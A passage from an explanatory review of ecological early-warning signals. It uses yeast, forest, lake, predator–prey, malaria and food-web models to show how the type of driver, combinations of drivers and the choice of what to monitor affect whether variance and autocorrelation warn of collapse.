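These rates produce a minimum viable density. A population that grew at the slow rate all day would multiply about 407-fold, too little to offset a 600-fold dilution. At the faster rate, without crowding, it would multiply about 3,000-fold. A population survives if it reaches N_c, where faster growth begins, early enough in the day to offset the dilution.

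The model also gives a formula for stability. Suppose one population starts the day 1% below the equilibrium density. At the slow rate it reaches N_c two minutes late, and a two-minute delay in the fast phase leaves it 1.33% behind. Crowding then closes most of the gap, because the population that is ahead runs short of room first. If the culture ends the day at 79% of its carrying capacity, only 21% of that 1.33% remains, which is 0.28%. In general, the fraction of a small gap that survives the day is (γ_high/γ_low)(1 − n*/K), where n* is the stable density measured at the end of the day, and so

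λ = −ln[(γ_high/γ_low)(1 − n*/K)]

The formula holds as long as a settled population begins each day below N_c, as it does in all the cases that follow. Stability therefore depends on how full the culture is by the end of the day. A nearly full culture corrects small differences faster than a half-empty one.

Starting from r of about 138,000 cells per microlitre, the equations give the following results when a single parameter changes by enough to bring r down to about 80,000:

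| | Start | Dilution factor up to 1,000 | K down to 108,000 | γ_low down to 0.192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable density | 139,000 | 92,000 | 80,800 | 130,900 |
| Unstable density | 1,300 | 12,500 | 1,300 | 51,100 |
| Resilience, r | 138,000 | 79,500 | 79,400 | 79,800 |
| Share of K filled | 79% | 52% | 75% | 74% |
| Stability, λ, per day | 1.27 | 0.45 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| Autocorrelation time, days | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
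| Largest proportional loss survived | 99% | 86% | 98% | 61% |

When dilution rises, each day's growth starts from fewer cells, and the culture is only about half full by the end of the day. Crowding then does little to even out differences in density, so small disturbances persist. When the carrying capacity falls, the cells have less room but still fill three-quarters of it, so recovery is almost as fast as before. The population loses resilience mainly because its stable density falls closer to the minimum viable density, which hardly changes.

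In the fold equation, the drivers differ in the ratio λ/r, which equals a near a fold. The ratio falls by more than a third when dilution rises to 1,000, and rises by about half when carrying capacity, K, falls to 108,000. Close to the fold, it approaches a constant for each driver, as the square-root rule requires, but the constant is about 15 times larger for falling carrying capacity than for rising dilution.

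Slower growth at low density leaves the stable density nearly unchanged but raises the minimum viable density almost forty-fold. Recovery slows because falling behind during the slow phase sets the population back more.

Sugar loss lowers both K and γ_low. At the same r, recovery is faster with either change than with dilution, which agrees with the measured paths. The model matches the order of the drivers but not the measured values. With these parameter values, its fold is at a dilution factor of about 1,170, whereas the measured populations collapsed at about 1,600.

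The coefficient of variation (CV) is a less clear guide to these differences than the autocorrelation time. If the daily shocks stay the same size in number of cells, the model's CV rises by 88% under dilution and by 75% under falling carrying capacity, mostly because mean density drops. If the shocks shrink in proportion to the population, the CV rises by 24% under dilution and by 2% under falling carrying capacity. The measured gap in CV between drivers therefore depends on both the cultures' stability and the kind of noise they experience.

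### Losses counted in cells or as a proportion

In the bottom row of the table, where K is 108,000, the population can lose 58,000 fewer cells than at the start, but it can still survive losing 98% of its cells. It is therefore almost as resilient as before to shocks that remove a fixed proportion of cells. If shocks are of this kind, the weak warning would accurately reflect a small danger.

In this model, dilution and carrying capacity (K) have equivalent effects when resilience is measured as a proportion. Dividing every density by K leaves a daily growth curve with only two constants, γ_high/γ_low and a combination of the dilution factor and K. Changing either dilution or K alters only the combined constant, so both drivers must take the population along the same path. For example, the population can survive an 86% loss and has a λ of 0.45 whether K is cut to about 22,000 or dilution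 is raised to 1,000.

Slower growth at low density changes the other constant, so it follows a separate path. The population in the last column can survive a 61% loss and has a λ of 0.63, whereas a population diluted to the same proportional resilience would have a λ of 0.18.

If the yeast experiments had used a proportional measure, sugar loss should still have given a weaker warning than dilution, because it slows the growth of sparse cells as well as lowering the carrying capacity. The model would predict no difference between the two drivers if sugar loss acted only through the carrying capacity. The size of the difference depends on how strongly sugar affects growth at low density.

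### Convex and concave paths

If the stability–resilience path ran straight from the starting point to the origin, a population that had lost 40% of its resilience would also have lost 40% of its stability. A convex path lies below that line because stability falls faster than resilience at first, while a concave path lies above it because stability stays high as resilience declines.

In the yeast model, stability falls proportionally faster than resilience along the dilution path, which is convex, and more slowly along the carrying-capacity path, which is concave. When 58% of the original resilience remains, the dilution path retains 36% of the original stability and the carrying-capacity path retains 86%. When 37% of the resilience remains, the figures are 19% and 75%. On the carrying-capacity path, 43% of the stability remains when carrying capacity (K) has fallen to 27,000 and only a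 tenth of the resilience is left.

Both paths end at the origin, so the concave one has to drop steeply at the end. Dai and colleagues caution against reading this drop as a later but more visible warning, because a storm, a disease or a bad season usually wipes out a real population before it gets that far.

If an accident occasionally removes 20,000 cells per microlitre, a population is doomed at the next accident once r falls below 20,000, so a useful warning has to come before then. Under rising dilution, λ has dropped to 0.08 per day by that point, and the autocorrelation time has grown from 0.8 to 12 days. Under falling carrying capacity, λ is still 0.65 per day and the autocorrelation time is 1.5 days, because λ falls steeply only at lower values of r. With the few dozen replicates and handful of days in the yeast experiments, an increase from 0.8 to 1.5 days would be hard to distinguish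 from sampling error.

Larger shocks require earlier warning. If each shock removed only 1,000 cells, the population could move much further along either path, and more of the late rise in the warning signal would be usable. Large, rare shocks therefore reduce the usable warning most for concave drivers.

According to Dai and colleagues, the order of the drivers does not depend on where a population starts. If the main pressure on a population switched from a loss of food to a rising death rate, they would expect stability to start falling faster relative to resilience. A manager might read the sudden increase in variance as a sudden increase in danger, when part of it would come from the change of driver.

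### A forest that gives no warning

Stability need not fall before a collapse. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) describes three balls resting on stands that have the same shape near the ball but end at different distances from it. A driver that gradually cut away the edge of one stand would bring the ball closer to falling without changing how it rolls back from a nudge.

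Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, describe a forest that behaves in this way. Trees in the Amazon draw water from the soil and release it into the air, which brings more rain. Where forest cover is above a critical level it can sustain itself, and below that level the trees die off and savanna takes over. If C is the share of land under forest, the model is

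dC/dt = gC(1 − C) − mC, when C is above C_crit

dC/dt = −mC, when C is at or below C_crit

where g is the rate at which trees spread and m is the rate at which they die. The forest settles at C = 1 − m/g, and small disturbances decay at a rate λ = g − m. Aridity, the driver, appears in neither expression. It only raises C_crit.

With g = 1 and m = 0.2, the forest covers 80% of the land and λ is 0.8. If aridity raises the critical cover from 20% to 70%, the loss of cover that the forest can survive shrinks from 60 percentage points to 10, and the ridge falls to a twentieth of its former height. But λ stays at 0.8, so variance and autocorrelation do not change. Mean cover does not change either, so the CV stays the same too. Dai and colleagues note that this driver traces a horizontal line on a plot of stability against resilience.

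The square-root rule fails here because it assumes a smooth growth curve. In the forest model, growth switches off abruptly at C_crit, so the curve has a sudden drop instead of a rounded arch. The drop moves until it reaches the stable equilibrium, which then disappears without the curve flattening there first.

Real forests presumably do not have a perfectly sharp threshold. If tree growth failed gradually over a few percentage points of cover, recovery would slow once the stable equilibrium was within those few points, so the warning would come when almost no resilience was left. The model is best read as the extreme case of a concave path. Menck and colleagues present it as a conceptual model and do not fit it to data, so it does not establish that the Amazon would tip without warning. They report that a damped, driven pendulum can show the same effects, which suggests that the problem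 is not limited to their forest model.

Their remedy is to measure the basin directly. They define basin stability as the share of possible disturbances from which a system returns, and estimate it by starting a simulation from many random states and counting how often the system comes back. With 500 starting states, the standard error is below 2.3 percentage points, even for systems with hundreds of variables. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) provides software that tracks this and related measures as a driver changes. One of these measures, the minimal critical shock, is the smallest disturbance from which a system may fail to return. For a single population threatened only by losses, it equals r. But all these calculations need equations for the whole basin, which ecologists seldom have.

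### Predicting a path from a rough model

A manager does not need to know where the fold is to tell whether a driver's path is convex or concave. Dai and colleagues used a model with only five growth parameters, and they describe its treatment of sugar as crude because they lowered either the carrying capacity or the low-density growth rate, never both together. The model still ranked dilution and sugar correctly by how much warning they give. They suggest that for other systems, a model that captures only the basic structure might be enough to indicate which drivers allow a strong warning.

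The yeast model partly supports this. Its predicted fold is off by more than a quarter, but it still produces the right ranking. The explanation based on the model, that diluted cultures end the day less full, does not depend on the exact parameter values. However, the researchers already had the measurements when they ran the comparison. Predicting a new driver's path before measuring it would be a harder test, and they did not report doing this for salt.

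The larger difficulty is knowing which parameters a driver changes. Lowering K and lowering γ_low are both reasonable ways to represent a shortage of sugar, but at the same r they give λ values of 1.09 and 0.63 respectively, so one path is concave and the other convex. Decades of laboratory work have shown that sugar affects both parameters in yeast, but researchers would often lack the corresponding knowledge for a fish stock in warming water.

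A rough model can also have the wrong kind of threshold. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025), a survey of the mathematics of biological networks, lists as an open problem how to tell from a network's structure or data which bifurcation best describes a coming shift. If a modeller gave the Amazon a smooth growth curve when the real one drops almost vertically, the model would predict a gradual slowing that the forest would not show.

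## When several drivers change at once

Under a single driver, an early-warning signal may be weak or, as in the forest model, absent. When two drivers change together, variance and autocorrelation can fall while the population becomes easier to destroy, and an observer would naturally mistake the fall for recovery. Dai and colleagues found this in simulations of their yeast model in which one driver eased while another worsened.

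### How stability can rise as resilience falls

If two drivers form the axes of a graph, each point represents a combination of conditions with its own stability and resilience. One set of contours joins points of equal resilience, and another joins points of equal stability. The gradient of each quantity points in the direction in which it rises fastest, at right angles to its contours.

Call the two gradients g_r and g_λ, and let E be an arrow showing how the two drivers change together. The system loses resilience and gains stability when

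g_r · E < 0 and g_λ · E > 0

The dot product of two arrows is positive when they are less than 90° apart and negative when they are more than 90° apart. E therefore has to point in a direction in which resilience decreases and stability increases. No such direction exists if the two gradients point the same way, but some do wherever the contours cross, and their range is as wide as the angle between the gradients.

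In the toy landscape, for example, stability is λ = 2β and resilience is r = 2β/3α. If α rises from 1 to 4 and β rises from 3 to 4, stability rises from 6 to 8, so the variance falls by a quarter. Resilience falls from 2 to 0.67, and the ridge drops from 4 to 0.59. Stability rises and resilience falls whenever both parameters rise and α rises by the larger percentage.

Close to a fold, λ and r fall in a fixed proportion, so their contours are almost parallel and few combinations of driver changes move them in opposite directions. The contours are more likely to cross further from the fold, at the moderate levels of stress where a warning would be most useful. Reversing the change produces a false alarm, in which the signals strengthen while resilience grows.

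### A simulated path through the yeast model

Dai and colleagues simulated 20 conditions along a straight line on such a map. The dilution factor fell from 1,000 to 600, which made life easier for the yeast, while the carrying capacity K fell from 176,000 to 52,800 cells per microlitre. Solving the growth model at both ends and halfway along gives these values:

| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
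| Dilution factor | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Carrying capacity, K | 176,000 | 114,400 | 52,800 |
| Stable density | 92,000 | 70,000 | 35,300 |
| Unstable density | 12,500 | 4,600 | 1,400 |
| Resilience, r | 79,500 | 65,400 | 33,900 |
| Share of K filled | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Stability, λ, per day | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Correlation between successive days | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Largest proportional loss survived | 86% | 93% | 96% |

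Resilience falls by more than half, but the recovery rate rises by about 80% because the culture ends each day closer to its carrying capacity. In this model, the cut in carrying capacity alone would slow recovery about as much as a 35% rise in the dilution factor, but the 40% cut in the dilution factor more than offsets this.

The autocorrelation would mislead an observer here, but the coefficient of variation (CV) might not. If the daily shocks stay the same size, measured in cells, the variance falls by 26%, but the CV more than doubles because mean density falls much further. If the shocks shrink in proportion to the population, the CV falls by 14%. Dai and colleagues write that the warning signals would fade along such a path, but the CV would fade only if the shocks shrank enough as the population did.

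Whether the population is in more danger at the end of the path also depends on the type of shock. Losing 50,000 cells per microlitre would leave the starting population well above its unstable equilibrium but would wipe out the final one. Losing 90% of its cells would cause the starting population to collapse, but the final one would survive. The path also takes the population further from collapse through dilution. At the start, the dilution factor is about 86% of the value at which the population would collapse, and at the end it is about 69%.

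The example therefore depends on counting losses in cells. Dilution and carrying capacity both affect proportional resilience through the same combined constant, so changing only those two cannot raise stability while lowering proportional resilience. This can happen if a driver also slows the growth of sparse cells. Suppose the dilution factor falls from 1,000 to 600 while γ_low, the growth rate of sparse cells, falls from 0.3 to 0.192 per hour. Stability then rises from 0.45 to 0.63 per day, while the largest survivable loss falls from 86% to 61%. Resilience counted in cells barely changes, but a slightly larger cut in growth would lower it too. Since sugar loss both slows sparse growth and lowers carrying capacity, combining less dilution with less sugar might mislead an observer whichever way resilience is measured.

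All of these results come from simulation. In the laboratory, Dai and colleagues found pairs of fixed environments in which one yeast population had more resilience but less stability than the other. Such pairs are expected when the dilution and sugar paths differ, and moving a population from one environment to the other would mean changing both drivers. Dai and colleagues did not ramp both drivers in an experiment, so nobody recorded how a population fluctuates during such a change.

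As an example outside the laboratory, Dai and colleagues describe a wildlife population whose habitat continues to fragment while people kill fewer of the animals. Conservation itself could easily produce this combination. If rising variance prompted a hunting ban, the ban might speed up recovery from small disturbances and reduce the variance, even as the shrinking habitat left the population less able to survive a bad winter. The manager would then have good reason to believe, mistakenly, that the ban had solved the problem.

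### Critical speeding up

Recovery can also speed up when a basin narrows. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, name this effect and work out the simplest case. They compress a landscape horizontally by a factor k and leave its heights unchanged, which makes the basin's curvature, and therefore λ, k² times greater.

If k is 2, the system recovers four times as fast and its variance falls to a quarter. The ridge is as high as before, but Titus and colleagues prove that the distribution of escape times is the same as if time ran k² times faster, so the average wait before a collapse also falls to a quarter. Compressing the toy landscape this way multiplies β by 4 and α by 8.

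Their ecological example is a species that loses territory to a competitor. With h for the share of territory it still holds and their parameter values, the model is

dx/dt = (x/h)(x/(1.5h) − 1)(1 − x/(2.5h))

The stable equilibrium is at 2.5h and the unstable one at 1.5h, so r equals h. The recovery rate at the stable equilibrium is 2/(3h). Halving the territory halves resilience, doubles the recovery rate and roughly halves the variance. The ridge also drops to half its height, so the population is in more danger than it would be from compression alone.

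Titus and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which random disturbances struck the population while its territory slowly shrank. The variance and autocorrelation, averaged over the surviving populations, dropped by more than 50%. Every population had collapsed by time 871, when the territory was about a tenth of its original size. In another 20,000 runs, they fixed the territory at one of ten sizes, and populations with less territory collapsed sooner.

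Habitat loss speeds up recovery in this model only because Titus and colleagues assume that individuals reproduce faster when they live closer together, which is why they divide x by h at the front of the equation. Without that division, the recovery rate would be 2/3 whatever the size of the territory. The basin would still shrink, but the variance and autocorrelation would stay the same, as they do in the forest model. Whether habitat loss speeds up recovery, slows it or has no effect on it therefore depends on how crowding affects breeding.

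In this model, a single driver can reduce resilience while increasing stability, so opposing drivers are not necessary. But when several drivers change at once, one may flatten a valley while another narrows it. Titus and colleagues point out that these effects could cancel, leaving variance and autocorrelation unchanged before a collapse. They suggest that this might explain why some recorded transitions showed no slowing beforehand, though they do not test the idea on any of them.

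An observer can't simply treat falling variance as a warning sign either. If the valley deepens as it narrows, falling variance may mean the system is safer. Titus and colleagues conclude that neither rising nor falling variance is reliable without a model of how the landscape is changing.

### Several drivers in four ecosystem models

Ecosystems outside laboratories usually face several pressures at once. Mongabay's *Combined effects of human activities increase risk to ecosystem services* (2024) reports on an analysis of more than 1,000 experiments with one to three human-caused stressors. Ecosystems facing more stressors were less able to maintain their functions. This result concerns how much damage several drivers do together, not how much warning they give.

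Willcock, Cooper and colleagues (2023) studied the timing of collapse in a larger set of simulations, reported in *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*. They ran four existing models a total of 330,000 times. In each run, the main driver worsened at a constant, randomly chosen rate. Some runs added one or two further drivers, some added random noise to the main driver, and some added both. They dated each collapse by finding the sharpest break in the record of fish, people, trees or phosphorus.

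The table gives results for runs in which the main driver worsened at about 30% of the fastest rate tested. The two middle columns show how much sooner the median collapse came than with the main driver alone. The last column covers runs without noise and gives the share of collapses that happened when the main driver was too weak to cause one by itself.

| Model and main driver | Extra drivers | Sooner with extra drivers | Sooner with strong extra drivers and high noise | Collapses below the main driver's own threshold |
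|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilika lagoon fishery, India: growth in the number of fishers | Climate change, fish prices | 2% | 38% | 1.2% |
| Easter Island: tree clearance | Farming capacity, tree deaths | 52% | 81% | 14.8% |
| Forest dieback: temperature | Other disturbance, such as clearance | 32% | 61% | 7.7% |
| Lake phosphorus: phosphorus input | Recycling within the lake, loss to sediment | 22% | 54% | 12.3% |

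The figures for extra drivers without noise come from the supplementary results and combine weak and strong extra drivers. The next column covers only strong ones, so noise does not explain the whole difference between the two columns. In the Chilika model, the median collapse date moved from 2047 to 2035. The simulated future began in 2015, so the collapse came 38% sooner.

A threshold measured for one driver may not hold once another driver changes. In the lake model, the main driver alone caused no collapse until its rate reached 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1. With one extra driver at 0.3, collapses began at 0.312, and with two they began at 0.270. In the yeast model, the critical dilution factor falls from about 1,170 at the original carrying capacity to about 870 at the end of the two-driver path.

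The effect of adding drivers varied widely between systems. Extra drivers hardly mattered in the Chilika model, where the growing number of fishers dominated, but they more than halved the time to collapse in the Easter Island model. The Chilika model is also the most complex of the four, with about 100 variables, and Willcock and colleagues think real ecosystems might likewise have more ways to stabilise themselves. They therefore suggest reading the numbers as worst cases.

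Willcock and colleagues did not calculate variance, autocorrelation or any other early-warning signal in these runs. They argue that such signals are less likely to appear when several fast drivers and extreme events cause a collapse, but they base this on earlier theory. The extra drivers generally added to the pressure, whereas the yeast simulation eased one driver while making another harsher. An earlier collapse leaves less time to collect data, so it could weaken a warning even if λ and r fell together as usual. The simulations cannot distinguish this problem from one in which stability and resilience no longer change together.

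### Warning signals in nine lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, calculated early-warning signals from long plankton records for nine lakes. They first looked for critical transitions, which they defined as abrupt shifts between alternative stable states. To count, a shift had to appear as a break both over time and in response to environmental conditions, and the plankton densities had to cluster around two separate levels. Four lakes met these criteria, each in either the phytoplankton or the zooplankton that graze on them, but not both.

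Of the resulting records, 44 led up to a critical transition and 242 did not. The researchers cut the records off before any shift and checked whether each method correctly gave or withheld a warning, which guessing would do half the time.

The most accurate method combined several plankton records, added observations one at a time, and gave a warning whenever a statistic rose far above its past average. It was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Even the yearly result may be no better than chance, since its 95% credible interval runs from 47% to 87%. The traditional method, which moves a window along a single record, was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. The machine-learning model EWSNet was right about 41% of the time.

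Such averages can hide very different errors. In one version, EWSNet caught 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly gave no warning in only 20% of the other records. Rescaling the data changed these figures to 12% and 77%. The researchers had also chosen whichever methods of removing trends and seasonal cycles worked best on the lakes with transitions, so a manager who did not know the outcome would probably do worse.

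O'Brien and colleagues recorded water temperature, nitrate and total phosphorus, three of the several drivers acting on these lakes. But they merged them into a single index, the weighted combination that captured the most variation, and used it to classify the shifts. Two years with quite different temperatures and nutrient levels can have the same score on such an index. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether signals worked better in lakes driven by nutrients than in lakes driven by warming, or whether they failed more often when the drivers moved in opposite directions.

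Opposing drivers could explain some of the failures, but so could several other factors. The records covered only 9 to 30 years, plankton numbers vary with the seasons, and some genera in a lake may not slow down before a shift. The researchers also classified the shifts from observational data and called the classification a "best guess". The study is good evidence against applying these signals to lakes without knowing how each lake works, but much weaker evidence about why the signals fail.

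### Experiments with two stressors

Separating these explanations would take an experiment that tested every level of one stressor with every level of another and measured early-warning signals throughout. No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have done this.

Carrier-Belleau, Pascal and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, kept zebra mussels for two months in 130 small aquaria, five for each combination of 13 fertiliser levels with or without a weekly pulse of salt water. Deaths began to climb more steeply at 70 grams of fertiliser without salt, but the first threshold came at about 27 grams when salt was added. Between about 30 and 90 grams, however, deaths in the salted aquaria fell as fertiliser increased, possibly because the extra nutrients gave stressed mussels more to eat. Adding the same stressor could therefore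 increase or reduce deaths, depending on the level of the other.

Carrier-Belleau and colleagues report that the variance in deaths rose towards the threshold in the aquaria without salt, but they do not report a similar rise in those with salt. The measurement is not well suited to testing whether a second stressor hides a warning. Each aquarium supplied one death rate at the end of the experiment, so the variance compares different tanks and does not track fluctuations over time. It also tends to rise without any slowing of recovery, because chance alone produces more variation between tanks as deaths among 15 mussels climb from almost none towards half.

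A more recent experiment compared two stressors without combining them. In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) filmed populations of *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, every three hours. Ten populations received a little more copper each day for ten days, and ten others received five predatory flatworms at once. Under copper, the cells slowed down, then shrank, then the early-warning signals appeared, and finally numbers declined. The predators did not produce this sequence.

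The contrast fits the idea that warnings depend on the driver, but it could also reflect speed, because the copper arrived gradually and the predators suddenly. Cerini and colleagues chose these two kinds of disturbance to compare them, and expected the sudden one to leave less time for a sequence to develop. No population faced both stressors together.

Yeast would be a good subject for the missing experiment. The two series that Dai and colleagues measured run along two edges of a plot of dilution against sugar. Measurements in the middle of the plot would show where the contours of stability and resilience cross. Slowly lowering dilution while reducing sugar could then test whether the signals fade in a living population as it loses resilience.

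## Where the stress falls and which quantity is monitored

Dai and colleagues could describe each yeast population in their experiments by its density alone, so they did not have to choose what to monitor. A lake or a food web has many measurable quantities, and most of them may show no slowing before a collapse. In Chen and colleagues' mixed yeast cultures, for example, the slowing was clear only when the researchers analysed both strains together. Changing the driver can also change which species shows the signal.

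### One slow direction

Weinans, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the direction of lowest resilience in multivariate complex systems*, illustrate the problem with a landscape for two interacting species. The system returns quickly after a disturbance that raises or lowers both species together, but much more slowly if the disturbance raises one and lowers the other. The combined total would therefore recover quickly and the difference between the species slowly, while counts of either species alone would show a mixture of the two.

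An eigenvector is a combination of changes that keeps its proportions as it fades. Each eigenvector has its own recovery rate, and any small disturbance is a sum of eigenvectors, although two can also pair up to form a damped oscillation. At a fold, only one recovery rate falls to zero, and its eigenvector is the critical direction. Recovery in the other directions may stay the same or speed up.

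Critical slowing down therefore shows up in a measurement only if random disturbances push the system along the critical direction and the measured quantity changes when the system moves that way.

### How steady fluctuations mask a growing one

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out what happens when the first condition is only partly met. They suppose that an observer measures a quantity at an angle θ to the critical direction, so that it combines critical fluctuations with unrelated ones that stay the same throughout. With μ for the distance left to the fold, as before, and the curvature a set to 1, the variance of the measured quantity is

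variance = σ_X²/(4√μ) + σ_Y²/(2β)

The first term, the critical part, grows without limit as μ approaches zero. The second term is constant, and β is the recovery rate in the unrelated direction. σ_X² is the noise strength in the critical direction multiplied by cos²θ, and σ_Y² is the noise strength in the unrelated direction multiplied by sin²θ.

Suppose β is 1, both noise strengths are 1, and μ starts at 0.5. The critical part of the variance is then 0.35 and the constant part is 0.5, so the total is 0.85. If an observer needs a 50% rise to detect a change, the total has to reach 1.28, which means the critical part has to more than double, to 0.78. That happens when μ is 0.103, after the driver has covered 79% of the distance to the fold. Without the constant part, the observer would have detected the rise at 56%.

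The delay depends on how strong the unrelated noise is:

| σ_Y relative to σ_X | Angle θ, if both directions are equally noisy | Distance to the fold covered at detection | Resilience left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 56% | 66% |
| 1 | 45° | 79% | 45% |
| 3 | 72° | 98.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 84° | 99.98% | 1.4% |

In theory, the variance always rises eventually unless the measured quantity is at exactly 90° to the critical direction. In practice, the rise in the last two rows comes too late to be a warning, because a chance disturbance would almost certainly have tipped the system by then. Autocorrelation has the same problem, because its measured value is an average of the autocorrelations in the two directions, weighted by each direction's share of the variance.

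An observer who does not know about the constant part will also think the fold is farther away than it is. In the case with equal noise, they would infer from a 50% rise in variance that 44% of the original distance to the fold remains, when the true figure is 21%.

Sometimes one measurement of an object shows a warning signal while another shows none. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also consider a ball that, unlike the one in the usual landscape picture, has momentum. As its valley flattens, the variance of its position grows without limit, but the variance of its velocity stays the same because it depends only on friction and noise. Chekroun and Lucarini likewise point to recent work in which quantities aligned with the unstable state on the ridge were far more informative than others.

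### A predator that collapses without warning

The formula assumes that the unrelated fluctuations stay constant. If they shrink as the fold approaches, the signal can reverse. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in a model of a predator that eats only adult prey. With J for juvenile prey, A for adult prey and P for predators, their equations are

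dJ/dt = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

dA/dt = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

dP/dt = AP − mP

The term J/(1 + J²) is the rate at which juveniles mature, which peaks when J is 1 and falls when they are more crowded. The driver is the predator's death rate, m. As m rises from 0.4 to the fold at about 0.553, predator density falls only from 0.84 to 0.80. Past the fold, it drops to about 0.10, while juveniles jump from 1.1 to 8.8. With fewer predators, more adults survive and breed, the juveniles become too crowded to mature, and the remaining predators run short of adults to eat.

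Boerlijst and colleagues raised m in steps of 0.001 and ran the model for 60,000 time units at each step. They added small random variations to the death rates in four different ways:

| Death rates that varied | CV | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles only | Rose in juveniles only | Clear signal in juveniles only |
| Adults only | No warning in any group | Fell in all three groups |
| All three, independently | Rose in juveniles only | Clear signal in juveniles only |
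| All three, identically | No warning in any group | Fell in all three groups |

The predator is the species under stress and the one that collapses, yet it gave no warning in any of the four cases. This is because, along the critical direction at the fold, predators change by only −0.09 units for each unit of change in juveniles. Adults do not change at all, because predators increase whenever A is above m and decrease whenever it is below, which holds adult density at m. The small predator component means that predator variance must eventually rise, but other fluctuations mask the rise until very late.

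Alignment explains why only juveniles can show the signal. Whether they do depends on which death rates vary. A temporary surplus of adults produces extra juveniles and predators in a fixed ratio, and the system recovers quickly from that combination, so variation in adult deaths hardly moves it along the critical direction. Identical variation in all three death rates moves it almost as little, because the effects of juvenile and predator deaths nearly cancel, leaving about a tenth of the effect that variation in juvenile deaths would have alone.

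The other two eigenvectors form a damped oscillation that fades faster as the driver worsens. Its damping rate is about 0.08 when m is 0.4 and rises to 0.45 at the fold. When this oscillation dominates the fluctuations, autocorrelation falls as collapse approaches, so an observer would think the system was becoming more stable.

Variation that affects only adults may be rare in nature, but a hard winter could easily affect all three groups at once. The usual choice of what to count makes this worse, since surveys of exploited fish stocks often cover only older individuals, as Boerlijst and colleagues note. The team also found silent collapses with other kinds of noise, at the model's second fold, and in a more detailed model that tracked body size. All three examples came from models that ecologists had already published, which suggests the problem is not a freak result, though how common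 it is remains an open question.

For two species that compete or help each other, Patterson, Strang and Abbott (2021), in *When and Where We Can Expect to See Early Warning Signals*, recommend generally monitoring the one whose own density limits it less. For a consumer and its resource, they recommend monitoring whichever has the smaller effect on the other. These rules also seem to hold in at least some larger communities, but using them requires knowing how strongly the species interact.

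### Four ways of eliminating malaria

In the predator model, the driver stayed the same and the noise changed. In *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination*, O'Regan, Lillie and Drake (2015) took one system to the same threshold with four different drivers, which is closer to Dai and colleagues' comparison. Their model tracks the numbers of infected people and infected mosquitoes in a population of 1,000 people. The threshold is the point at which the average number of new human cases resulting from each infected person falls below one. It is a transcritical bifurcation, so infections decline smoothly to zero instead of collapsing, but recovery from small disturbances still slows beforehand.

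The four drivers were control measures that grew a little stronger every day. O'Regan and colleagues simulated each measure 500 times, recorded the number of infected people weekly, and calculated the statistics over a moving window half the length of the record. They tested how well the trend in each statistic distinguished these runs from runs in which no driver changed.

| Control measure | Change from start to threshold | Length of record | Faster recovery rate at threshold, per day | Autocorrelation as an indicator |
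|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | Bites per mosquito per day: 0.3 to 0.02 | 400 weeks | 0.11 | Strong |
| Removing mosquitoes | Mosquitoes: 10,000 to 44 | 1,424 weeks | 0.11 | Strong |
| Drug treatment | Length of infection: 100 days to 11 hours | 320 weeks | 2.35 | Weaker |
| Insecticide that shortens mosquitoes' lives | Mosquito lifespan: 10 days to 1 hour | 1,280 weeks | 22.5 | Weaker |

Variance and the coefficient of variation were good indicators under all four measures. Autocorrelation worked well when the measure reduced transmission, but poorly when it made infected people recover sooner or mosquitoes die sooner.

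O'Regan and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from the second eigenvector, but they did not test this separately. The system has two recovery rates, which start at about 0.25 and 0.91 per day. The slower one reaches zero at the threshold whichever control measure is used. Bed nets and mosquito removal also lower the faster rate, to 0.11, so fluctuations last longer in both directions. Drugs and insecticide raise it, so fluctuations last longer in one direction but fade sooner in the other, and the two effects oppose each other in the weekly counts. Record length alone does not explain the difference, because autocorrelation did well with 400 weeks of data under bed nets and poorly with 1,280 weeks under insecticide.

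Variance worked as a warning signal, but whether it rose or fell depended on the driver. It rose when mosquitoes became scarcer and fell when drugs shortened infections. In the drug model, the variance in the number of infected people fell from about 1,360 at the start of the campaign to about 310 halfway through. A health agency that had learned from mosquito removal to look for rising variance would wrongly conclude that drug treatment was failing.

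The CV rose under every measure, but the falling mean is a simpler explanation than slowing. Over the first half of the drug campaign, the average number of infected people falls from 989 to about 285, so the CV rises from 0.037 to 0.062 even though the variance shrinks. Any successful campaign reduces the mean, so comparing it with an uncontrolled disease overstates the CV's performance. The CV was also the statistic least affected when O'Regan and colleagues assumed that clinics missed some cases, which is a practical advantage.

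The two measures under which autocorrelation performed poorly are also the least realistic. No drug can cure malaria in 11 hours, and no campaign could reduce the average mosquito's life to an hour. Real programmes also combine measures, so the difference between drivers is better evidence about how the mechanism works than about which statistic a malaria programme should use.

### The same species under different stresses

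Stress can enter a food web at any species. In the doctoral thesis *The distribution and value of early warning signals in food webs*, Malpas (2025) simulated 100 webs, each with 5 plant-like producers and 10 to 15 consumers. In each scenario, Malpas reduced one consumer's maximum feeding rate in 100 steps until the web was about to lose a species. Repeating this for every consumer gave 1,273 scenarios. Malpas measured the strength of a species' signal as Kendall's τ for the trend in its autocorrelation as the stress increased.

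The typical species gave no signal, with a median τ of 0.01, but almost every species gave a strong signal in some scenario. On average, a species' τ ranged from −0.45 to 0.86, depending only on where the stress fell. A reliable indicator species under one driver could therefore be useless or misleading under another.

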